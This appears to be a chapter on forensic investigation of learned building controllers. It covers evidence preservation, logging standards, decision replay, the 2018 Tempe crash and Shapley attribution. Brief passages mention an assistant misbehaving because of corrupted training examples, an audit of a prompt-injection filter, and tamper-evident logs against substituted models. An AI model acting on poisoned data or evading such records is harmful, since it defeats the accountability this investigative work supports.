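Similar difficulties arise with software agents that use language models to carry out tasks over many steps. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of a security incident with such an agent should contain. They list delays, inconsistent clocks and conflicting data among the technical obstacles. They also go beyond the incident framework of Ezell and colleagues by recommending a record of what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, so that investigators can detect tampering.

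### Which evidence disappears first

When investigators examine an ordinary computer, they collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with working memory and ending with archives. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this *order of volatility* to AI systems and ranks nine layers of evidence. Its running example is an assistant built on a language model, so some layers fit a fan controller only loosely.

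| Layer, shortest-lived first | Nearest counterpart in the isolation room | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the chips that run the model | The network's intermediate results | The vendor, if it had set up recording beforehand |
| 2. The complete input assembled for the model | m and h as the policy received them | The vendor, if it saved them |
| 3. Data in transit | The fan command on the network | The contractor or vendor, if a capture was running |
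| 4. Working memory of the host computer | The running control program | The vendor |
| 5. Operating logs | The vendor's decision log and the building's trend logs | The vendor and the contractor |
| 6. Documents that the model looks up | Changeable settings, such as which sensor feeds which input | The contractor and the vendor |
| 7. Records of an agent's actions and its saved memory | Stored policy memory, if any | The vendor |
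| 8. Model weights | The policy's coefficients | The vendor |
| 9. Training data and history | The records or simulator behind the policy | The vendor |

According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, recovering the first layer after an incident is largely an aspiration and usually requires recording equipment installed beforehand. This matters less for a small policy, because investigators can recompute its intermediate results from the inputs and the weights if both were kept. The second layer is more valuable here, because if the values m = 9 and h = 1 are lost, nobody can be sure what the policy received.

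At the hospital, protecting people comes before preserving evidence, so staff should restore the fan to a safe speed, or move the patient, without waiting for an investigator. If a second person is available, they can meanwhile copy the priority array and note the drive switch's position. The hospital should then stop the logs from being overwritten, export them, and ask the vendor in writing to keep its records and the current policy.

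Weights should rank higher than eighth for controllers that keep learning. They rank eighth because a developer normally has a stable copy, but with daily retraining, as in the chiller trials, the weights that produced Monday's action could be gone by Tuesday. A hospital using such a controller should ask the developer to save the weights within hours of a failure.

Investigators must be able to show that the evidence hasn't changed since they collected it. They usually compute a *hash* of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes, and log everyone who handles the file afterwards. This works for trend exports and model weights. A configuration that is still in use can keep changing, so investigators need a dated copy, which shows the configuration only as it was when they made the copy.

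### Who can reach the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. With *white-box* access, an investigator has the model's weights, training data and training history. With *grey-box* access, the investigator has the deployed system's logs and configuration, but not the model itself. With *black-box* access, the investigator can see only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. In practice, an investigator may have only some of the records at a given level, such as weights without training data or logs without configuration.

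Suppose a cloud vendor runs the isolation-room policy on its own servers, and a controls contractor maintains the building management system. The vendor has white-box access. It can feed 9 Pa into the policy and check whether any reading in the training data was that high. The contractor has something close to grey-box access, with the building's logs, the priority array and the list of which sensor feeds which input. It can check for overrides, schedules and wiring errors, but cannot inspect the policy itself.

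The hospital depends on both companies. It has black-box access to the controller: it can see the pressure reading and fan speed on an operator's screen, and it can measure the pressure at the door with its own gauge. With the gauge, it can show that the sensor is wrong and that the room's pressure has reversed. With the trend of fan speeds, it may be able to show that the fan slowed on command. It cannot show why the policy slows the fan when suction seems high, or whether anyone tested that behaviour. The people who breathed the air in the corridor have even less access, since they must ask the hospital for everything.

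Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this pattern the "volatility reachability inversion". The shortest-lived evidence survives only if someone arranged to record it, while the most durable evidence, which is often the most useful for explaining a failure, usually stays with the developer. The party that first suffers the harm is therefore often the least able to get the evidence that would explain it. They argue this from how companies supply AI systems, not from a count of investigations, and say nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a set of real cases.

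For buildings, the claim is right about the policy but too pessimistic about the plant, because a gauge costs little and the fan is in the hospital's own plant room. The paper's example, a financial assistant that makes an unauthorised transaction, offers no comparable physical evidence.

Access also affects how confident investigators can be in their findings. In that example, the model's provider links the assistant's behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm that used the assistant reaches a medium-confidence finding from its logs, and an outside regulator reaches a low-confidence one. These ratings don't account for a vendor's incentive to prefer some answers when it investigates its own product. Dehghantanha and Homayoun do warn, though, that many white-box methods are approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce, so their results can suggest a cause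 but don't prove it.

*Version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between an action and the exact model and configuration that produced it, would help the hospital without giving it the model. The vendor could hash the policy file and settings, sign the hash, and send it to the hospital with each command. If the vendor later produced a file for examination, an investigator could hash it and compare the result with the hash from 02:10. A match would show that the vendor had identified this file at the time and had not substituted a repaired version afterwards. It would not prove that the file produced the command, which an investigator would have to test by replay. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe attestation as a missing capability. Without it, an outside investigator has to trust the vendor's account of which version was running.

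### Guidance for operators of physical equipment

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, written with agencies from five other countries, covers AI in operational technology generally. Under this guidance, owners should inventory their AI components and everything that relies on them, and log the inputs and outputs of both. The log should allow forensic analysis of AI decisions and record the AI system under a separate identity from ordinary users and machines. Owners should also establish a known good state or safe thresholds so that staff can tell when to restore a system from backup.

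The most detailed logging example in the guidance is an audit trail with timestamps, inputs and outputs, for software that predicts maintenance needs and can only read data from the plant. That software's outputs are recommendations, so the trail can end with them. But a controller's output passes through limits, a network and a motor before it affects anyone, so the same three fields would omit the last third of the decision record.

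Several of the recommendations on contracts would reduce the hospital's dependence on its suppliers. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to:

- keep control of where suppliers store data from their equipment and who can use it;
- write incident response and audit capabilities into cloud contracts;
- require vendors to disclose any sign that an AI product can act inappropriately;
- ask whether the product can run on the owner's premises without a constant connection to the vendor.

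Running the policy on site would give the hospital physical access to the decision log and the host computer's memory, though the vendor could still encrypt both. A hospital has the most bargaining power to obtain these terms before it signs the contract, because after a failure it would be asking for help from a company that may be preparing its own defence.

The agencies encourage owners to try interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, but call it "an open question" whether such techniques would be adequate for operational technology. They offer no test results either way, so this is a caution and not a finding against the tools. It is still a reason for a hospital to buy complete decision recording before explanation tools. Investigators with a complete record can apply better explanation methods as they appear, but an explanation stored at 02:10 cannot replace inputs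 that nobody kept.

### Two draft logging standards

Standards bodies are preparing two documents on AI logging, partly to support the logging duties in the European Union's AI Act. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, is the more technical of the two. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of the European standard prEN 18229-1, relies on the international text and connects it to the Act.

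Both standards were still unfinished on 5 June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that day that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment. The enquiry was due to close on 27 July, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), a listing by Serbia's standards institute. *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), a German project page, already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but lists the German edition as planned. Hospitals can borrow from the drafts when they write contracts, but the wording may change.

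Under the 2025 international draft, logs can include sensor data, outputs, decisions, error messages and snapshots of the model's state. These categories would cover most of the decision record, but the draft does not require logs to include them. Developers must choose which events to log according to risk, and log the relevant inputs and outputs often enough to manage that risk. They must also justify the accuracy of their timestamps and specify what happens when the log's memory fills up. Entries should follow the order of events where technically feasible. A vendor that followed these rules would have had to justify a 15-minute logging interval for a room that can become unsafe in five minutes.

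VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, adds that the log must include error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and any fallback. None of these would have appeared at 02:10, because the sensor sent a reading, the policy processed it and the fan ran as commanded, all without reporting an error. The international draft also lists unusual and out-of-domain inputs as triggers for logging. A reading of 9 Pa would qualify, but only if someone had entered the room's maximum of 5 Pa in the software.

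The European draft deals better with a stuck sensor because its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. The pressure in a working isolation room changes whenever someone opens the door, so a perfectly steady reading is an event worth logging.

As CEN explains it in connection with the AI Act, traceability means that an authority or provider can use the automatic logs to check that the system ran as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. These checks roughly correspond to whether the action at 02:10 was unapproved or contrary to purpose. The logs could contain enough for both checks but not enough to explain why the policy chose 48 per cent.

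The European draft also requires the provider to keep logs for longer if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, until the harm can be identified and attributed. For an isolation room this could be a long time, since tuberculosis can appear months or years after exposure. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up gradually. It may also end before a slow disease is detected.

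### Objections to keeping full records

Storing records costs little for a controller that acts every five minutes, but engineers also have to capture values from several companies' systems, give them a common decision number, secure them and check that the logging still works. ISO/IEC notes in its draft that logging can slow an AI system down, and that developers often discover what they should have logged only after the system is in use. A hospital can limit the expense by keeping full records only for rooms where a wrong command could injure someone. It can test the records before handover by asking the vendor to reconstruct one ordinary decision from them.

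Fan speeds and pressure readings from an isolation room may reveal private information about patients. A pressure trace can show when staff opened the door and when the room was in use, and anyone who also has the admissions list could infer that a particular patient had an infectious disease. The decision record doesn't need a name or a diagnosis, so the hospital can keep patient data in a separate system with separate permissions. Removing the room number from copies sent to the vendor would also help. Some risk remains, because the hospital's investigators will eventually need to link the decision record to patient data to find out who was exposed.

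Vendors have a stronger case on trade secrets. The weights may be their most valuable asset, and even a long record of inputs and outputs could help a competitor train an imitation. But the hospital can hold hashes instead of weights, and an independent examiner can query the policy on the vendor's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The international draft, as VDE summarises it, permits third-party access only where the recipient can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and later deletion. Pustozerova and colleagues treat the balance between forensic detail and intellectual property as an open research problem. Until it is resolved, hospitals and vendors will have to negotiate access in each contract.

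Tampering is the hardest problem, because the company that writes the decision log may also be the company under investigation. Intruders may attack the log too. A chain of hashes, in which each record contains the hash of the one before, is a partial defence. If someone later changes the 02:10 record, its hash no longer matches the copy in the 02:15 record. The vendor could still rewrite the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest hash to the hospital. Any change to earlier records would then conflict with a copy the vendor cannot alter. The chain cannot prevent someone from writing a false record. To catch that, the hospital needs its own meter on the fan motor and its own gauge at the door, with readings stored where neither the vendor nor the contractor can change them.

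## Reconstructing the events and replaying the decision

Once the hospital has secured its records, its investigators can try to produce a timeline, a replay and an explanation. A *timeline* lists what happened and when. For example, at 02:10 the sensor reported 9 Pa, the controller commanded 48 per cent fan speed, the fan slowed, and the room's pressure rose above the corridor's. A *replay* runs the same version of the controller on the recorded inputs to check whether it produces the recorded action. An *explanation* gives the reason those inputs led to that action, for example that the policy subtracts 6 percentage points of fan speed for every pascal of measured suction above 5 Pa.

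Investigators can have a timeline, a replay or an explanation without the other two. A meter on the fan motor and a gauge at the door are enough for a basic timeline, even if the vendor refuses to hand over the policy. A replay can return the same fan speed of 48 per cent a hundred times without showing why the controller chose it. An explanation can sound convincing without a timeline or a replay to support it. Someone who knows that electricity was expensive at 02:10 might say the controller slowed the fan to save money, but the price accounts for only 8 of the 32 points by which the speed fell.

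*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the evidence that AI systems leave behind and rates how well forensic methods can answer different questions. According to the catalogue, established methods can determine what actions an AI system performed, but linking those actions to a user's input needs new techniques. It was written with criminal cases in mind, many involving chat assistants. The link is easier to establish for a fan controller with two inputs, because a replay can test it directly.

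The word "replay" can also mislead readers of an incident report, because it can mean playing back stored outputs. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident records for software agents, distinguishes rerunning a live model from reconstructing a past run from a sealed record. One of its reconstruction modes substitutes the model's stored responses, so the result is the same every time. This helps establish a timeline, but it cannot test the controller, because the controller never runs. If someone had forged the 48 per cent in the log, playback would reproduce the forged figure.

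### The replay procedure

The replay has to run on a computer that cannot command the real fan. *DNative-Twin* (2026), a framework for reconstructing the decisions of software agents, likewise requires that its replay copy have no authority to act on the outside world. The investigators then take five steps.

1. They align the clocks, using the errors they measured earlier, so that the inputs are the ones the controller had at 02:10 and not those from five minutes before or after.
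2. They rebuild the observation, m = 9 and h = 1. If the decision record lacks the preprocessed values, they run the original preprocessing software on the raw ones.
3. They load the version in force at 02:10 with its settings, input scaling and memory, and compare its hash with the one the vendor sent that night.
4. They run it, with the recorded random seed if it used one.
5. They compare the result with the recorded action, within a tolerance they fixed beforehand.

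The replay for the isolation room should return 48 per cent. The trend log rounds speeds to whole numbers, so any result from 47.5 to 48.5 could appear as 48, and half a point is a reasonable tolerance. A tolerance of ten points would be too generous because it would accept 56 per cent, the speed a version with no price adjustment would produce.

Replaying several hundred ordinary decisions first is a good way to check the set-up, but not to check that the investigators have the right version of the policy. When electricity is cheap and the sensor works, this policy always returns 80 per cent, and many others might too. The investigators should therefore also run the neighbouring versions on the 02:10 inputs. If last month's version also returns 48 per cent, they can't tell from the replay which of the two was running, but they will know that the behaviour predates the latest update.

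Investigators can judge whether a replay is worth attempting before they pay anyone to run it. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) describes a check that compares the evidence against six conditions without running a model. These include the exact model version, the full input and memory state, the seed or stated limits on randomness, and enough information to recreate the surroundings. The check returns a verdict of possible, degraded or impossible, with a list of what is missing. One condition, a record of the data available to a monitoring program, has no counterpart in a fan controller, but the other five apply. A hospital that had only a 15-minute trend log would get a verdict of impossible.

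### What the result shows

A match shows that this version of the policy, given these inputs, was enough to produce 48 per cent. It also makes some other explanations less likely, such as a technician typing in a low speed, because the technician would be unlikely to pick the same number. It does not show whether the sensor reading was accurate, whether the fan ran at the commanded speed, or why the policy responds to 9 Pa as it does.

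Version attestation affects what the investigators can conclude from a matching replay. If the file's hash matches the one from 02:10 and the replay gives 48 per cent, they can use the file for further tests, such as running it with inputs of 6, 7 and 8 Pa. If the replay gives 48 per cent but the hash differs, the vendor has supplied a different file or different settings, which produce the same speed for this input but may not at 6 Pa. If the hash matches but the replay gives another speed, the fault is most likely in the inputs, the memory or the investigators' setup, though the vendor may also have signed one file while running another.

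When the policy chooses at random and nobody kept the seed, the investigators can run it many times and see whether 48 per cent falls within the spread of results. A match shows that the policy could have produced the action, and roughly how often it would, but not that it did so that night.

A mismatch shows only that the reconstruction differs somewhere from the original. Suppose the vendor trained the network on readings divided by 10, so that 9 Pa enters it as 0.9. If the investigators load a settings file that divides by 20, the network receives 0.45 and returns 72 per cent, its output for 4.5 Pa. They might then accuse the vendor of supplying the wrong model when only the scaling is wrong. *DNative-Twin* lists every missing or substituted item as a possible source of divergence. Investigators should keep a similar list and check it first after a mismatch.

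### What defeats a replay

A silent update is the simplest obstacle to a replay. In the running example of Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the regulator preserves the assistant's outputs and the version name the provider reported, but later learns that the provider has already updated the model. A name such as "version 4.2" does not prove which model ran, because a vendor can change the file behind the name. Suppose the isolation-room vendor has since made the policy ignore readings above 5 Pa. A replay would then return 72 per cent, the same result as with the scaling mistake, and the hospital might conclude that somebody else had slowed the fan.

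Without attestation, investigators can look for signs that someone replaced the model. Staeves and colleagues consider established techniques adequate for this question, and list software packages, hosting agreements and the automated tools that install new versions as evidence. But the vendor holds most of that evidence. The controls contractor can still replay the parts it has, for example by sending 80 per cent through a copy of the building management system's logic and checking whether it comes out as 48. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, the firm runs a similar test and finds that a suspect document alone does not reproduce the assistant's behaviour.

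Controllers that keep learning raise the same difficulty more often. A policy that changes after every decision has 288 versions a day, and at 40 megabytes each they would take up about 11.5 gigabytes. The vendor could save fewer copies and repeat the learning from the last saved copy, but this would require the same data in the same order and the same random choices, and any small difference would carry over into every later version. Freezing the policy between approved updates is simpler for a room where a wrong command can injure someone.

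A replay can use the correct file and still give a wrong answer if the policy's memory has been lost. For example, a variant of the isolation-room policy might respond to the average of its last three readings. If these were 5, 5 and 9 Pa, the average is 6⅓ Pa and the fan speed is 80 − 8 − 8, or 64 per cent. A replay that starts with an empty memory uses only the 9 Pa reading and returns 48 per cent. Starting the replay earlier and feeding in the preceding observations corrects this. This variant needs only two earlier readings, but a network with a long memory could need hours of data.

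*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), an audit of software that filters out malicious instructions to AI systems, found such an effect in real records. One rule blocked requests only among the first 48 it received, and identical inputs had different outcomes depending on when they arrived. The effect was visible only because the test set happened to contain repeated inputs. The audit also could not check the filter's thresholds, because the software had not logged the score they applied to. A controller that acts when an internal score crosses a threshold should log that score.

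Replaying a decision on a different computer is usually harmless, but it can occasionally change the result. Many neural networks store numbers to about seven digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect their total. Adding 0.4 to 10,000,000 and then adding another 0.4 leaves 10,000,000, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds up to 10,000,001. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders. For a policy that computes its fan speed directly, the effect should be far smaller than half a percentage point. But when a controller picks the best of many candidates, like the one in the chiller trials, two candidates may have almost equal scores, and a change in the last digit can switch the choice from 72 per cent to 48. Investigators should use the same type of hardware as the original where possible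 and compare the predicted scores as well as the final choice.

### A fan speed chosen at random

Suppose a different policy draws each fan speed from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 72 per cent and a standard deviation of 8. A speed of 48 per cent is three standard deviations below the mean:

(48 − 72) / 8 = −3

The probability of a draw that low or lower is about 0.00135, or 1 in 740. At 288 independent decisions a day, such draws would occur on average 288 × 0.00135 = 0.39 times a day, or roughly once every two and a half days.

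A probability of one in 740 does not prove a malfunction, since the investigators chose to examine this decision because it was strange. The policy makes 2,016 decisions a week and, even with nothing broken, has a 93 per cent chance of producing at least one speed of 48 per cent or less in that time.

The neighbouring decisions are better evidence. If the controller drew each speed independently, it would almost certainly return the fan to a higher speed at 02:15, and it would choose two such low speeds in a row about once in five years. A stuck sensor would make it keep choosing the same low speed for as long as the sensor was stuck and electricity was expensive. Three or four consecutive readings of 48 per cent would therefore be strong evidence against chance.

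If the vendor kept the seed and a count of the random numbers already used, a replay can reproduce the exact draw. Otherwise the investigators need many runs. Among 10,000 runs they should expect 13 or 14 speeds of 48 per cent or less, but with only 1,000 runs, they have about a one-in-four chance of seeing none. However many runs they do, they cannot establish what this policy would have drawn that night if the inputs had been different.

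Such a policy would also have a worse fault. The room loses all its suction at 60 per cent speed, and the policy would choose a lower speed about 19 times a day. It would go below the 70 per cent needed for 2.5 Pa about 116 times a day. The hospital should then ask why anyone approved random choices for that room, since the developer can usually remove the randomness from this type of policy after training by always using the mean.

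### Replaying the room in a simulator

Replaying the policy shows what it would command. Engineers can then work out what the command would do to the room with a building simulator, which computes pressures, temperatures and flows from equations describing the building. In the invented case, the room's one equation subtracts 0.25 Pa from the normal 5 Pa for each percentage point of fan speed below 80.

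A real simulator's coefficients are estimates. Suppose the engineers know only that each percentage point of fan speed changes suction by between 0.20 and 0.30 Pa. At 48 per cent, suction is between −1.4 and −4.6 Pa. The pressure reverses anywhere in that range, so the simulator supports that finding. At 71 per cent, suction is between 2.3 and 3.2 Pa. The required minimum of 2.5 Pa falls inside that range, so the simulator cannot show whether the room met it.

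The range may be too narrow. Engineers usually fit the coefficients to data from normal operation, when this fan runs between 72 and 80 per cent. Using them at 48 per cent assumes that the ducts and door seals behave the same way far outside the conditions anyone has measured, and failures often happen in such conditions.

Simulator errors can also create behaviour that the real building never had when the policy and the simulator run together, each feeding its output to the other. Suppose the simulator overstates suction by 1 Pa. With the fan at 80 per cent and electricity cheap, it reports 6 Pa, so the policy slows the fan to 74. The simulator then reports 4.5 Pa, the policy returns the fan to 80, and the cycle repeats every ten minutes. In the real room, the reading stays at 5 Pa and the fan speed never changes. Before connecting the policy, engineers should feed the recorded fan speeds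 into the simulator and compare its pressures with the door gauge's readings.

For a single room, a physical test is better evidence than a simulation. Once staff have moved the patient and cleared the air, they can run the fan at 48 per cent for five minutes and read the gauge. Simulators are more useful for dangerous or expensive tests, such as filling a staircase with smoke or cutting off the cooling in a working data centre.

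### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Although the case involves a car rather than a building, the records were good enough to show how much an investigation can establish.

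Uber gave the board the data its software had recorded and a playback of the sensor and vehicle data from before the crash. The investigators used these to build a timeline, and the car's movements matched the data from Volvo's own recorders. The software had reported no sensor or system failures. Lidar, which appears in the timeline, measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software classified her as | Predicted path and response |
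|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
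| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around her is no longer possible, and the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

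The car began to slow before the software recognised an emergency because it was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, following a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before impact. A reader looking at the speeds could mistake this slowing for a reaction to her.

The software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman as she walked steadily across the road. By design, whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement. The software also did not consider crossing the road a likely goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross there.

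NTSB identified further design decisions that left little protection once the software had misjudged her path:

- When avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 0.71 g (7 metres per second squared), the software held back for one second. Uber feared violent braking after false alarms. The operator received no alert during that second.
- If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, the software did not brake hard just to reduce the force of impact.
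- Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands.
- About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the video of its operators.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The board concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

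The board explained far less about the perception model, the part of the software that classified objects. It did not say what in the model caused the change from "vehicle" to "bicycle", or whether the bicycle's wheels, her dark coat, the lighting or a shortage of similar training examples played a part. The report says the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. That explains the bad path predictions but not the wrong classifications, since the report also describes how the software handled people it had classified as pedestrians outside crosswalks. Elsewhere the board says only that "object identification is a challenging task for any ADS" (automated driving system).

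There is also no replay in the strict sense. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the software as version 2018.071.3p1 but describes no new run of that version on the recorded sensor data. Uber instead ran the data through software from September 2018, and reported that this version would have recognised the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The result suggests that the new software could avoid this crash, but it does not explain the old version's mistakes. Because Uber had changed several things at once, it also does not show which change made the difference.

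Volvo also ran a simulation to test how its disabled safety system would have responded. In 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car avoided her 17 times and struck her at under 10 mph the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a person walking in a straight line at constant speed, so the results may be optimistic. In a physical test, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model of car towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed down significantly. This evidence supports roughly what the board concluded, that Volvo's system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

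### Applying the lessons to buildings

Staeves and colleagues tested their catalogue on the Tempe investigation's public file. They found 30 AI-related pieces of evidence and assigned each to a stage of an AI system's life. One piece fits two stages, so their table has 31 rows. Twenty-six rows fall under governance and quality assurance, which covers documents such as policies, training rules and audits. Four concern the system in use, such as sensor data and classifications, and one concerns how the model fits into the larger system. None concerns acquiring or preparing training data, developing the model or deploying it.

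The assignments involve judgement, and the board may have seen material it did not publish. Even so, the count fits what the report explains well and what it leaves out. The investigators had ample evidence about rules and people but, on this mapping, published none about how the perception model had learned to classify objects.

Staeves and colleagues recommend starting with governance documents and often treating the model itself as a last resort, because no reliable method exists for analysing it. Starting with the documents suits buildings well. Much of what went wrong at Tempe came from rules that engineers had chosen, and a building controller also has conventional software around it that fills gaps in data, rejects bad readings and applies limits. In the isolation room, investigators would find that nobody had written a rule to reject readings above 5 Pa. But they shouldn't leave the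 model until last, because running a small policy on one night's inputs takes minutes and doesn't require understanding how its network works.

The five minutes between two fan commands is more than 50 times as long as the whole Tempe sequence, from first detection to impact. Clocks that agree to within a few seconds are therefore enough to match a fan command to the right pressure reading, whereas at Tempe tenths of a second mattered. Staff also have time to intervene if an alarm alerts them to a problem.

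Building recorders usually store much less than the one in Uber's car, a development vehicle that logged the software's intermediate conclusions as well as its final commands. Without the classifications and predicted paths, the Tempe timeline would show little more than a car travelling at about 44 mph and then slowing slightly. Investigators have similarly little to work with when a building management system logs only pressure and fan speed. To match the Tempe record, the system would need to store a full decision record plus any predictions the controller made, such as the pressure it expected at 48 per cent.

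The hospital also lacks the official role of the NTSB, which Congress charged with investigating such crashes. Even the NTSB relied on the developer for the software's data, and its technical report lists a group of one board investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving group and a Volvo director. Volvo's recorders gave the investigators an independent check on the car's movements, but not on the software's classifications. The hospital's own gauge and meter would give it a similarly partial check.

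## Explaining one decision from the controller's inputs and outputs

To find out why the policy chose 48 per cent, the hospital's investigators can change its inputs after a successful replay and see how the fan speed responds. They can use these runs to estimate how much each input contributed to the drop in speed, fit a simpler model that people can read, or find the smallest change in the inputs that would have kept the room safe.

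These methods are hardly necessary for the isolation room. Running the policy on every reading from 0 to 12 Pa in steps of 0.1, at both a low and a high electricity price, takes 242 runs, and a plot of the results would show the whole rule. The methods are meant for controllers like the one in the chiller trials, which had 50 inputs. Trying just three values of each input in every combination would take about 7 × 10²³ runs. The isolation room is useful for learning the methods because anyone can check the results against its formula.

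Most of this work requires running the policy on chosen inputs. A hospital that has only its own logs can fit a simpler model to them, but it can't find out what the policy would do at a reading that never occurred.

### Dividing the drop among the inputs

*Feature attribution* gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. The scores are relative to a *baseline*, a set of input values chosen to represent the ordinary case. Several studies of learned control use Shapley values, from a 1953 method for dividing a payout among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between the baseline action and the actual one.

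To compute the scores, investigators start from the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the fan speed changes at each switch. The order of switching can matter, so they average over every possible order. Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Large Language Model-Based Interpretable Machine Learning Control in Building Energy Systems*, give the formula for the score φᵢ of input i:

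φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. For a single decision, v(S) is the controller's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

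With a baseline of m = 5 and h = 0, the isolation room needs four runs.

| Inputs switched to their 02:10 values | m (Pa) | h | Fan speed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 80 |
| Sensor only | 9 | 0 | 56 |
| Price only | 5 | 1 | 72 |
| Both | 9 | 1 | 48 |

Switching the sensor before the price lowers the speed from 80 to 56, and switching it afterwards lowers the speed from 72 to 48. Both drops are 24 points, so the sensor's score is −24. Switching the price lowers the speed by 8 points in either order, so its score is −8. The two scores add up to the full change of −32 points, as Shapley values always do.

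The order makes no difference here because the policy simply adds the two effects. Suppose that a different policy slowed the fan only when the reading was high and electricity was also expensive:

u = 80 − 8 × max(0, m − 5) × h

This policy also returns 48 per cent at 02:10. Switching either input alone leaves the fan at 80 per cent, so whichever input is switched second accounts for the whole 32-point drop. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of 16 points. Cheap electricity would have prevented the whole drop, though a reader might conclude from these values that it would have prevented only half. Shapley values divide a difference among the inputs and do not establish what caused it.

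### How the baseline changes the scores

The baseline m = 5, h = 0 represents a working sensor and cheap electricity. Other baselines are just as defensible and give different scores for the same decision by the same policy.

| Baseline | Baseline fan speed (%) | Sensor's score | Price's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working sensor, cheap electricity (m = 5, h = 0) | 80 | −24 | −8 |
| Working sensor, expensive electricity (m = 3, h = 1) | 72 | −24 | 0 |
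| Stuck sensor, cheap electricity (m = 9, h = 0) | 56 | 0 | −8 |
| Average over the first two | 76 | −24 | −4 |

Each row explains the decision relative to a different baseline. The second compares 02:10 with other expensive hours, so the price contributes nothing to the attribution. The third explains why the fan slowed further when the price went up, where the sensor contributes nothing because it was already stuck. A vendor who wanted to draw attention away from the policy's response to bad readings could report only the third row without stating anything false. An attribution is therefore of little use in an incident report unless the report also gives the baseline and the reason for choosing it.

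Software usually takes the last approach and averages over a set of recorded inputs, called background data. It also has to approximate, because 50 inputs have about 10¹⁵ subsets. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version called KernelSHAP. It picks a sample of subsets, fills in the missing inputs with values from the background data, and runs the model on each completed set of inputs. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, and the weights are the scores.

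Engelhardt and colleagues tested how much background data this requires. They used six simulated control tasks (a lunar lander and five robots) with 8 to 27 inputs and 2 to 8 outputs, and took the scores from 1,000 background samples as the reference. As few as five samples gave tolerable errors, and representative samples chosen by clustering worked better than random ones. Because the reference came from the same method, this shows that the scores are stable but not that they are correct. All the background data came from the agent's ordinary runs, so the test didn't compare different kinds of baseline.

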